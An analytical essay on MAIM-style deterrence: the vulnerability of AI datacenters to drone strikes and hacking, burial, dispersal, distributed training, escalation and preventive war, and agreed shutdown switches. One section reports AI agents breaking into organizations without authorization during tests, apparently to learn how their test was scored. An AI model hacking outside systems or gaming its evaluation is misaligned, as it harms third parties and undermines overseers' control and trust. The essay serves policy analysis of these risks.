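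The Iranian drones that struck Amazon's datacenters damaged buildings and cut off power, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. Datacenters have guards, fences and cameras to keep out intruders, but these don't protect against missiles, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026).

AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones," which have separate power, cooling and networks but lie within 100 kilometers of each other. A region can survive losing one zone, but AWS had not planned for losing two. In the UAE the drones disabled two of the three zones, and several banks, two payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruptions.

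In May, Amazon expected the repairs in the UAE to take several months, according to Bug's *Popravak podatkovnih centara u UAE-u i Bahreinu trajat će mjesecima*. But more than six months after the attack, The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* counted more than 130 computing services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. Amazon had restored five in each place. In September it gave up on recovering anything stored only in one of the UAE zones, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, and the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline. Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, but Amazon says most had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

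A few drones kept these sites down for longer than two 90-day training runs, while the blackouts that hackers caused in Ukraine lasted hours. The comparison with a frontier datacenter is imperfect because these were ordinary cloud sites. AI datacenters are usually much larger, which makes them easier to hit. Repairs might also have gone faster in peacetime, since fighting continued in the region and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz held up construction supplies. An AI developer would probably fare like Amazon's customers. It could carry on if it had backups and spare chips elsewhere, but otherwise it might lose everything.

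### How much would burial cost?

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building datacenters underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. No underground datacenter on the scale of Stargate Abilene is publicly known, so the estimate can't be checked against a real case. The commercial market is tiny by comparison. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* describes a Kansas company that quoted a cryptocurrency firm $64 million for an underground datacenter with executive suites. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, calls such bunkers an expensive niche, though the Gulf strikes have revived interest in them.

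At the estimated pace, Abilene would take six to ten years to build instead of two, and Colossus 1, which reportedly took 122 days, would have taken 12 to 20 months. Developers are moving toward faster, lighter construction instead. According to Ambition Capital's investment newsletter *The Race for the Warm Shell*, a concrete datacenter usually takes 18 to 36 months, but Meta recently put up five large fabric tents in about three months.

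A state that waited for its bunkers to be finished would fall behind in the AI race. It could keep building datacenters on the surface while it dug, but then most of its compute would stay exposed for years.

The cost estimate is plausible for a whole country but looks too high for one site. The Wall Street Journal estimates that each gigawatt of AI capacity costs $50 billion or more, including servers and infrastructure. Burial would not change the cost of the chips. If everything except the servers costs $15 billion and burial triples that, a one-gigawatt site would cost an extra $30 billion. Burying all 20.4 gigawatts that Epoch AI tracks would cost about $600 billion extra. Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, so a worried superpower could probably find the money over several years.

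The heat problem that Hendrycks and Khoja raise is harder to solve with money. Nearly all the electricity a datacenter uses turns into heat, which has to leave the rock. Cooling towers that removed a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone would need about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. The towers, pipes and power lines would have to come to the surface, where a rival could attack them without reaching the chips.

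Burial would therefore protect the chips, the most expensive part of the site, and leave the rest exposed. The owner could repair a cooling system much sooner than it could replace 100,000 chips, so each attack would shut the site down for less time. Depth also doesn't guarantee safety from a state with the right bombs. In 2025, for example, the United States struck Iran's enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

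The UAE is considering putting the most sensitive parts of its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, such as facilities holding military data, inside mountains, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials also plan to add interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. Jammers and nets are among the cheaper defenses and might have stopped some of the drones that hit Amazon's datacenters, but they would do little against the missiles that China or the United States could use.

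### Can developers train a model across distant sites?

Dispersal makes a training run harder to stop if the remaining sites can continue after others are disabled. Suppose a run with 60 days left is spread equally over ten sites and a rival disables three. If the work divides perfectly, the other seven can finish in about 86 days. If the whole run had been at one site, the rival could have stopped it with a single attack.

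Developers already spread some training runs across several datacenters. Google did this with its largest Gemini 1.0 model in 2023, and again with Gemini 2.5. Microsoft has built a dedicated fiber network connecting its Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin. These companies have private, high-capacity connections because the chips must keep exchanging model updates during training.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much network capacity the sites need. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), each stored in two bytes. After each training step, each site sends the other a full set of updates, which is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table assumes that a step takes 10 seconds.

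| Connection between the sites | Time for one exchange | Time added if they exchange after every step | Time added if they exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion bits a second | 1.6 seconds | 16% | 0.16% |
| 1 trillion bits a second | 16 seconds | 160% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion bits a second | 4.4 hours | 160,000% | 1,600% |

Exchanging updates less often helps a great deal. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains separately for many steps before the sites combine their results. In the original experiments on small models, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Prime Intellect, one of the startups that have trained models across continents, used a version of it in 2024, and its chips spent 83 percent of the time computing.

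A frontier model, though, may learn less from the same amount of computation if sites combine their results less often. Even so, a state with good fiber connections could probably spread a frontier run over several large sites with a moderate slowdown. Spreading it over hundreds of small sites with ordinary internet connections would be much harder.

Dispersal protects better against missiles than against hackers. Dispersed sites often run the same software, so a flaw that lets hackers into one may let them into all. A training run spread across several sites also slows down or stops if they lose contact. The distance between sites has to suit the threat, too. Amazon's zones were far enough apart to escape the same fire or flood, but not the same air raid.

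A state can disperse datacenters much more easily before it builds them. After the Iranian attacks, Emirati officials began planning to spread datacenters across the country instead of building most of them on a single 26-square-kilometer campus. Reuters reports that the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE, will probably stay at the original location because construction has already begun.

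### Could better security or secrecy do the job?

Tighter security is the cheapest and least disruptive way to escape the threat of shutdown. A developer can disconnect its cooling controls from outside networks, limit what each employee can reach, and check new equipment for tampering, all without moving the datacenter. These measures would remove many of the methods on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder and leave a rival to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing.

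But Harris and Harris warn that a developer cannot add security at the end, because essential infrastructure takes years to arrive and redesigning a chip is slow. A datacenter built around insecure components may stay insecure until its owner replaces them. Spare parts are a simpler precaution, and EnterpriseAM lists them among the options for Gulf operators. A site that keeps a spare transformer and spare pumps can recover from sabotage that would otherwise close it for a year.

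Secrecy is less promising for the largest sites. The exact location of Stargate UAE was not publicly known when Iran's armed forces released a video in April 2026 with a map of where they said it was. The map placed the site near Al Dhafra Air Base, and two people familiar with the project confirmed that location to Reuters. If Iran could find a one-gigawatt datacenter under construction, the United States and China could surely do the same.

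A state would have a better chance of hiding smaller amounts of compute. A 20 MW cluster could sit in a disused mine, or in a factory that already used a lot of electricity and gave off heat, without a new power line that others might notice. But matching New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would take about 50 such clusters, with fast connections between them and thousands of people who knew what they were for. A state could more easily hide enough compute to continue some research after a shutdown than enough to win a race in secret.

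### Allied territory and orbit

Building on an ally's territory gives a country more sites, and sometimes cheaper power and quicker permits. The Gulf states offered American companies all three, but they are within range of Iran, which fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE during the war, far more than at Israel. An ally that hosts another country's datacenters can be attacked over a dispute in which it has little say. EnterpriseAM reported that in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any government in the region that gave land, energy or money to AI companies helping Iran's enemies.

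Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has mostly continued, and in September Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the region's technology by 2030. But insurance costs have risen sharply, and a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious. People familiar with the 5-gigawatt campus told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had still not signed a lease there.

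An American datacenter in the UAE might deter a Chinese attack because the attack would draw in another country. It might also be a more tempting target, since destroying it would probably provoke Washington less than destroying a datacenter in Indiana. Iran's choice of targets does not show which effect is stronger, because its drones could not have reached Indiana.

Building datacenters abroad also gives the host country power over them. Emirati officials could shut down a site in Abu Dhabi by cutting its electricity, even if its American owners objected. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, opposed building there even before the war because it would make the United States depend on other countries for something essential. China has a similar problem. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models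 in Southeast Asia to get access to Nvidia chips. The United States might be able to stop that work without an attack, by pressuring the host countries.

Orbital datacenters would not need a host country and would be out of reach of drones and saboteurs, but they barely exist. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027. A one-gigawatt orbital datacenter would need about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels, assuming the panels convert 30 percent of sunlight to electricity. It would also need large radiators, because there is no surrounding air or water to carry heat away.

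Countries can easily track each other's satellites, and several have shown that they can destroy satellites. China shot down one of its own weather satellites in 2007, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris. Thousands of small satellites would be harder to destroy than one large one, and the debris from trying could endanger the attacker's own satellites. Hackers could also attack the ground stations that control a rival's satellites.

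### Does remote siting prevent harm or invite attack?

The remote siting that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would reduce the number of people an attack killed. Separating training from everyday services could also limit the harm to civilians. Amazon's sites in the Gulf ran banking apps and payments, so ordinary people lost those services when Iran struck, whatever its intended target was. An attack on a remote site used only for research would not disrupt such services.

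A remote location makes a threat against the site more believable, and MAIM depends on believable threats. A president who would never bomb a suburb might bomb an isolated building in a desert at night, especially after a warning that gave the staff time to leave. The rival would know this and might be more careful about starting an intelligence recursion.

The same change makes a mistaken attack more likely. In the earlier example of an alarm about a secret Chinese recursion, attacking was the better choice if the alarm was more than 10 percent likely to be genuine. If remote siting halves the harm from a mistaken attack, ignoring a real recursion becomes 18 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, up from nine, and the threshold falls to about 5 percent. Washington would act on weaker evidence, and would be right to do so by its own calculation. The reduced harm might also tempt a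 government to attack for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a dispute over Taiwan.

Placing datacenters far from cities is still worthwhile if an attack is likely either way. It is less attractive if governments hold back from attacking mainly because they might hit a city. Remote sites lower the threshold for an attack, but better inspections could make up for this by reducing false alarms.

### What happens as models need less compute?

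Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a task that takes 900 MW today will take 300 MW in a year and 100 MW in two. A rival that can find and disable every 900 MW site may not know where every 100 MW site is.

The rate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year. The table shows how this range affects the 900 MW task if the chips do not improve.

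| Compute needed halves every | Yearly improvement | Power needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | About 500 MW | About 275 MW |
| About 7.6 months | 3 times | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | About 170 MW | About 32 MW |

These estimates come from models released between 2012 and 2023. They measure how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to whether it can do dangerous research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the improvement came from methods that help large models more than small ones. If so, a state with a small hidden cluster would gain less than the table suggests. But progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

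Efficiency matters most to a state that fears a particular capability, such as designing a biological weapon. As efficiency improves, more sites could produce that capability each year, and shutting down the largest ones would prevent less of it. Efficiency matters less to a state that mainly fears falling behind, because the methods that make a small site more useful do the same for a large one. Whoever has the most compute can still be ahead, so the largest sites remain worth threatening.

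A shutdown also leaves the developer with any copies of the model it has stored elsewhere. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Amazon lost data only where customers had kept it in one place, and no serious AI developer would keep its best model in one building. The staff would also still know how they had trained the model, what had failed and what to try next.

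Copies of a model are of little use without chips to run them. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an intelligence recursion involves 10,000 copies of an AI researcher working at once, and a developer that had lost its largest sites might be able to run only a fraction of that number. A shutdown could therefore slow a recursion even after the model had escaped. But it could not undo the model's creation, so the threat is most useful while a run is in progress.

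### Would a rival notice in time, and could a treaty stop it?

How much warning a rival gets depends on the method. Burying a datacenter is slow and conspicuous. The Abilene site has roughly four million square feet of buildings, and fitting that much floor space underground with 10-meter ceilings would mean excavating about 3.7 million cubic meters of rock. Using an existing mine would require less digging, but the work would still take years, and the power lines and cooling equipment would reveal it. It would also be hard to keep the people involved from talking, as six people involved in the Emirati plans told Reuters about them.

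A rival would see a dispersed network being built but might not know what it was for. Cloud companies build in many places to be close to their customers, and new fiber between two datacenters could carry a training run or ordinary business traffic. Better computer security, by contrast, may be invisible from outside. A developer could shut out a rival's hackers within weeks, and the rival might find out only when it tried to use its access.

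A rival would also struggle to distinguish defenses against theft from defenses against a shutdown. The table gives rough judgments of what common measures do.

| Measure | Against theft of the model | Against a rival's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data leaving the servers | Strong | Weak |
| Vetting of staff | Strong | Moderate, since it keeps out saboteurs |
| Cooling and power controls cut off from outside networks | Weak | Strong against hackers only |
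| Jammers and nets against drones | None | Weak against a major power's missiles |
| Deep burial or missile interceptors | Very weak | Strong while cooling and power survive |

Deep burial and missile interceptors are the clearest signs that a state wants to resist another state, because neither is needed to protect a model from theft. But they do not show which state it wants to resist. If the UAE puts interceptors around American datacenters to stop Iranian missiles, the sites will also become harder for China to attack. Beijing could reasonably worry about that even if it accepts that the interceptors are meant for Iranian missiles.

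A treaty could probably limit buried datacenters and interceptors, because both are large enough for satellites to find and count. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance with the ABM Treaty. The parties might agree to keep the largest training clusters above ground, with no more than a fixed number of interceptors nearby. They would have to allow exceptions for sites that face attack from third parties, and each exception would weaken the limits.

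Limits on computer security would be much harder to verify and probably unwise. Inspectors would have to confirm that Chinese hackers could still break into a site, and criminals and the site's own AI systems could also exploit any flaw left in place. Limits on dispersal would interfere with the ordinary business of cloud companies unless they applied only to training runs above a certain size, in which case inspectors would have to know what the chips at each site were doing. Without that access, a treaty could stop a state from putting its datacenters under a mountain but not from quietly making them much harder to hack.

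## Could a shutdown start a war?

A state that shuts down a rival's datacenter may want only to stop a training run, but the rival must interpret the shutdown while it is happening. The rival could mistake it for the start of a war, or lose military systems that ran at the same site. It could also retaliate against something more valuable than a datacenter. And a government that expects to lose its chance to stop a rival may attack sooner.

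### When spying looks like preparation for an attack

Hackers usually have to spend months inside a network before they can do serious damage. The US military calls this work operational preparation of the environment. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China, explains that defenders who discover intruders often cannot tell whether the intruders are preparing an attack or just spying, because both require the same access. Intruders can also change their purpose without leaving any sign. The hackers who caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout may have started out as spies.

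Suppose engineers at New Carlisle find Chinese malware during a confrontation over Taiwan. They are more likely to find it then because defenders search harder in a crisis. The hackers may have broken in years earlier to follow Anthropic's progress, but Washington could not safely assume they were only spying. If it thought Beijing was about to shut down the site, it might disable the hackers' computers first, and Beijing could take that as the first attack.

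Where intruders are found gives some indication of what they want. Spies have good reason to read a developer's email but less reason to enter the controls of its cooling pumps, and according to the study, hackers in industrial control systems are more likely to be preparing an attack. A state that wanted only to monitor its rival could therefore make its intentions clearer by staying out of the cooling and power systems. MAIM gives states a reason to enter them, because a state that plans to shut down a datacenter has to prepare in the systems where intruders look most threatening.

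Cyberattacks have rarely led to war. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* cites surveys, simulations and studies of past incidents that found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation, perhaps because most of the attacks did limited damage. But when the study appeared, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since they developed their cyber forces in the mid-2000s, so the evidence did not cover cyberattacks during such a crisis, which is the case that matters most. The study also found that US policymakers recognized the danger of mistaking spying for an attack, but it found no sign that China had carefully assessed that danger.

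### When a datacenter also serves the military

Nuclear and conventional forces often depend on the same satellites, radars and communications. *Escalation through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) argues that this overlap could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one by accident. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both nuclear and conventional missiles. An enemy might disable one to help its conventional missiles get through, and the United States might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. Acton calls this a "misinterpreted warning." A state might also fear that it would soon lose the systems it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and act while it still had them.

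Cyber operations make such mistakes easier. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that malware could spread by accident from non-nuclear military systems to nuclear ones, much as Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz. A state that knows its rival has skilled hackers may also blame them for an ordinary malfunction. Large training runs fail several times a day for routine reasons, so in a crisis their operators would see many faults that they could mistake for attacks.

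Acton is concerned with nuclear forces, and there is no public evidence that any country's nuclear command system depends on a frontier AI datacenter. But armed forces already use commercial AI. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Suppose that Beijing shuts down a datacenter to stop a training run, and that the site also runs models that help American commanders analyze satellite images of the Taiwan Strait. The commanders would know that China had just attacked their country, and they would be less able to tell whether an invasion of Taiwan was coming. They would probably prepare for one, and Beijing would see the preparations.

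This danger could grow as governments rely more on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that a race will encourage states to automate nuclear decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A shutdown could then interfere with systems that a government considered essential to its survival, even if the attacker didn't know they were there.

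Kroenig and Massa, in *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, reject the idea that a state will use its nuclear weapons because it might otherwise lose them. They point out that states have often used weapons suited to both nuclear and conventional missions without starting a nuclear war. The war in Ukraine also supports their view. Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar in May 2024 and destroyed nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a Ukrainian nuclear attack to follow. Russia might interpret the same losses differently during a confrontation with the United States.

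Kroenig and Massa also think such systems may help deter attacks. By the same reasoning, a datacenter with military customers might be safer than one without, because a rival would know that attacking it risked war. That would help keep the peace but weaken MAIM, since the rival's threat to shut down the site would be harder to believe. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a wargame study of cyber threats to nuclear forces, notes that researchers largely agree these threats create dangerous incentives but cannot yet say which paths to nuclear war are most likely.

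### Attacking before the chance is gone

A state may also go to war because it expects to be weaker later. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among five ways an AI race could cause a catastrophe, and says such a war is most plausible if the leading state can't convincingly promise not to dominate the others. Such promises are hard to believe because nobody could enforce them once the leader was strong enough to break them.

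*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines when this fear would lead to an attack. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four considerations in the version RAND published: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever gets it first.

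A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations fit together. Let L be the loss to a state if its rival uses AGI against it, P the probability that the rival would do so, and s the probability that an attack prevents it. Let r be the cost of ordinary retaliation, e the probability that the attack leads to nuclear war, and D the loss from that war. Attacking is worthwhile when PsL is greater than r + eD, or

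e < (PsL − r)/D.

The table shows the highest risk of nuclear war that a leader would accept if r is 10 and D is 1,000.

| What the leader believes about the rival's AGI | If an attack has a 60% chance of working | If it has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A 50% chance of a loss of 100 | 2% | None |
| A certain loss of 100 | 5% | 1% |
| A certain loss as bad as nuclear war | 59% | 19% |

A leader's belief about how bad it would be to lose the race matters more than anything else in the table. A leader who thinks losing would be as bad as a nuclear war will accept a better than even chance of nuclear war to avoid losing. MAIM depends on leaders fearing a rival's superintelligence enough to sabotage it, but the same fear makes them more willing to risk a war. Clark describes a similar problem for people who advise governments, who could make an attack more likely by explaining how powerful AI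 may become.

The second column shows why the RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, favors dispersed, hardened and redundant datacenters, which make an attack less likely to succeed and therefore less tempting. Supporters of MAIM oppose such defenses because they could also protect a breakout.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low. They also think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. MAIM's supporters worry mainly that a state that is behind will attack the leader. But a state that already had AGI would know what AGI could do, and might be strong enough to attack with less harm to itself. If the United States got AGI first, China might therefore face the greater danger of attack while it was trying to catch up.

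Shutdown capabilities can also put pressure on a government to attack before it loses them. If Chinese hackers learned that New Carlisle's operators were about to replace the software that gave the hackers access, Beijing would have to use that access soon or lose it. Washington would face a similar choice if it learned that Huawei was about to move Horinger's chips into a bunker. Either government might attack without evidence that its rival had started a recursion, because it would soon be unable to stop one.

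### What followed attacks on nuclear programs?

Israel faced such a deadline before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on June 7, 1981. Iraq expected to start the reactor within months, and the Israeli government said that bombing it once it was running could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. The raid wrecked the reactor. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back at Israel.

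It is less clear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that before the attack Iraq was drifting toward the option of building a bomb but had no real weapons program. Using Iraqi sources, she finds that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret program based on enriched uranium, which did not need the reactor. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had not built one, but the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program before it could succeed or fail.

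Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and did not publicly admit it until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. Israel's silence probably helped, because it allowed the Syrian government to avoid public humiliation.

Iran retaliated for attacks in 2025 and 2026. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on June 22. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Iran fired more than 500 missiles at Israel during the 12-day war. It also gave warning and then fired 14 missiles at a US base in Qatar in response to the American strikes. A ceasefire began the next day.

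Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The strikes had damaged the program but made it harder to monitor. On February 28, 2026, about eight months after the first strikes, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran again. This time Iran retaliated across the Gulf, including against Amazon's datacenters. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja had compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The second war makes that comparison less reassuring, though the war had other causes too and so does not prove that the first strikes failed.

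In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) studied when states attacked nuclear programs, or considered doing so, between 1941 and 2000. They found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the target before, the target was highly autocratic, and the two had divergent foreign policy interests. All three conditions would hold for a US attack on China. But the targets in the study did not yet have nuclear weapons and could not have destroyed their attackers, so the findings may not apply to a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

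The Soviet Union and China in 1969 are a closer comparison. After deadly clashes on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union did not attack. China had tested its first bomb five years earlier, and fear of nuclear retaliation may have helped prevent an attack, but it can't be the whole explanation for such restraint. The United States had also considered attacking China's program before that test, when China had no bomb to retaliate with, and decided against it.

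The mild responses of Iraq and Syria are therefore a poor guide to how the United States or China would respond to an attack. The lesson about secrecy applies more readily, because it does not depend on the target being weak. A strike on Horinger could persuade Beijing to turn a commercial project into a secret military one, and Chinese companies that now publish some of their models might stop. Washington would then know less about Chinese AI than before the attack.

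### Where would the victim strike back?

A state that lost a datacenter might have trouble finding an equivalent target. Suppose Washington disabled Horinger, which has about 170 MW of power. Beijing could disable 170 MW of American compute in response, but this would hurt the United States less because it has much more compute than China. Beijing could instead shut down all of New Carlisle, which is about six times as large as Horinger. It might consider this proportionate because each country would have lost one of its most important sites, while Washington might see it as a sixfold escalation.

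Beijing might instead choose another kind of target, such as the American energy and water systems that Volt Typhoon has entered. If people died as a result, the original dispute about a training run would hardly matter. Retaliation could also fall on a third country, as Iran's did in the Gulf.

Officials can check the damage to a power line within hours, but developers may need weeks to find out whether a hacker has also corrupted their model. A government that had to respond before then might assume the worst.

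### Could a government tell a rogue agent from a rival?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without authorization on July 11–13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

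Anthropic had similar problems. On July 30, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

Suppose the target had been Horinger, and American and Chinese warships had been facing each other near Taiwan. Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders using stolen credentials and could have traced them to an American company, which is much what they would expect from an American military operation. If Beijing had asked Washington for an explanation on July 13, Washington might honestly have denied involvement, then learned a week later that the attack had come from the United States. Beijing would have had good reason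 to distrust Washington's next denial.

To respond sensibly, Beijing would need to know whose computers the attack came from, whether a person had ordered it, and whether that person worked for the government. The first is often easiest to establish. Records of what the agents wrote to each other could help establish the other two, since investigators used such records to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. But an American company would hold those records, and Beijing could suspect it of hiding or forging some. The company would also be reluctant to show a rival government how its most advanced agents worked.

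Real accidents also give governments a new excuse for sabotage. If Washington sabotaged Horinger, it could claim that a company had lost control of its agents, and the events of 2026 would make that believable. The excuse might help both governments avoid a war if Beijing chose to accept it. But if a company really did lose control of its agents, Beijing might suspect that Washington's true account was the same excuse, especially if Washington had used it before.

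Acton's warning about third parties applies here. A criminal group or another country could launch an attack using agents on rented American computers, and Beijing might blame Washington.

AI could also mislead officials trying to find out what happened. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The analyst's report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A similar mistake about the source of a datacenter attack could be just as dangerous, and officials might have less time to catch it.

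The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to in September could reduce the danger. If Washington suspected that an American company was responsible for an attack, it could use the channel to warn Beijing before it was sure. That would require companies to tell their government as soon as they suspected a problem, and officials on both sides to answer during a crisis. Neither government has publicly shown that the channel would work that way.

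### Which of these risks can supporters of MAIM answer?

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss their escalation ladders in advance. If both governments understood that a brief cooling failure at a training site was a warning about AI, the victim would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. This is a good way to reduce the risk that a state will misread a deliberate, acknowledged shutdown. It helps much less with hidden intrusions, because a state that announced them would lose its access. An agreed ladder also wouldn't help a government determine whether an attack was a signal from its rival or the work of a rogue agent.

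Reversible measures would reduce the pressure to retaliate, since the victim could get its datacenter back and the two governments would have time to talk. They would help less at a site with military customers, where losing an intelligence service for a day during a crisis could have permanent consequences. A government that expected only one chance to stop its rival might also reject a temporary halt and try to destroy the site.

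In their broadest reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from the race to build superintelligence, not from MAIM. They suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Critics of the race share much of this view. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence, above all that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, also imply a greater risk of war between major powers.

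This is a convincing answer on preventive war, because abandoning MAIM would not remove a state's reason to fear its rival. A reliable and reversible way to stop the rival might even make war less likely by giving a frightened government an alternative to bombing. But preparing for sabotage adds risks that the reply does not cover. The race does not require China to keep malware in New Carlisle's cooling system, or the United States to plan strikes on Horinger. If both countries made such preparations routine, each would have more intrusions to discover in a crisis and more reason to interpret them as the start of an attack.

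Acton recommends that states limit their own riskiest cyber operations and agree on norms of behavior. For datacenters, this could mean staying out of sites that run military systems, provided that each government told the other which sites those were and kept its largest training runs elsewhere. Governments would have to avoid putting a few military computers in every datacenter as protection. Such rules would not restrain a rogue agent, since neither government would have chosen the attack. In that case, the most important thing would be for the company to quickly recognize the agent as its own and tell its government.

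## What changes when the vulnerability is agreed rather than threatened?

If two governments agreed on a shutdown procedure in advance, neither would have to guess who had stopped a datacenter or why. But each would have to trust the other not to tamper with the switch or use it as leverage in other disputes.

### How a threat and an agreement compare

| | Shutdown by threat | Shutdown by agreement |
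|---|---|---|
| Credibility | The attack may fail, or the rival may not dare to order it | The owner may have disabled the switch |
| Visibility | The attacker hides its methods | Both governments can watch a test |
| Reversibility | Depends on the damage | Good, if the owner can restart without the rival's permission |
| Durability | Fades as defenses improve | Lasts until a party cheats or withdraws |
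| Abuse | Risks retaliation, so a government may save it for emergencies | Costs little to use, so a government may use it over trade |

A shutdown deters a breakout only if it would probably work and the rival would probably order it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese hackers have a 70 percent chance of stopping an American breakout, and that China's leaders are 50 percent likely to risk a war by ordering them to try. The chance of a shutdown is then 35 percent. With an agreed switch, China's leaders would be using a right that Washington had granted, so they might be 90 percent likely to use it. If the switch also had a 90 percent chance of working, the overall chance would be 81 percent, well above the 60 percent that deterrence required in the example where a failed breakout left a state with nothing.

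The advantage disappears if Washington might have tampered with the switch. If the chance of the switch working drops to 60 percent, the overall chance is 54 percent, which is too low to deter.

Open tests can reduce doubt about whether an agreed shutdown switch would work. One government could shut down a single hall of the other's datacenter for an hour while inspectors watched. Hackers who ran the same test would reveal their methods. But a test shows only that the switch worked that day. The owner has the most reason to disable it just before a breakout, so a switch that had passed every test for ten years could still fail when it was needed. Testing at short notice would make tampering riskier, because the owner couldn't predict when it might be caught.

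An agreement may also last much longer than a hacker's access. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, though the United States had to give only six months' notice to leave. A state that withdraws openly at least warns its rival, while a defender who finds and removes a hacker may give no warning.

Each government that signed an agreement would have to decide what to do with its existing means of sabotage. If Beijing kept malware in New Carlisle's cooling system after signing, Washington would have good reason to doubt that Beijing meant to follow the agreed procedure. If Beijing gave up the malware and Washington later disabled the switch, missiles might be Beijing's only remaining way to shut the datacenter down.

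### How far do the existing proposals go?

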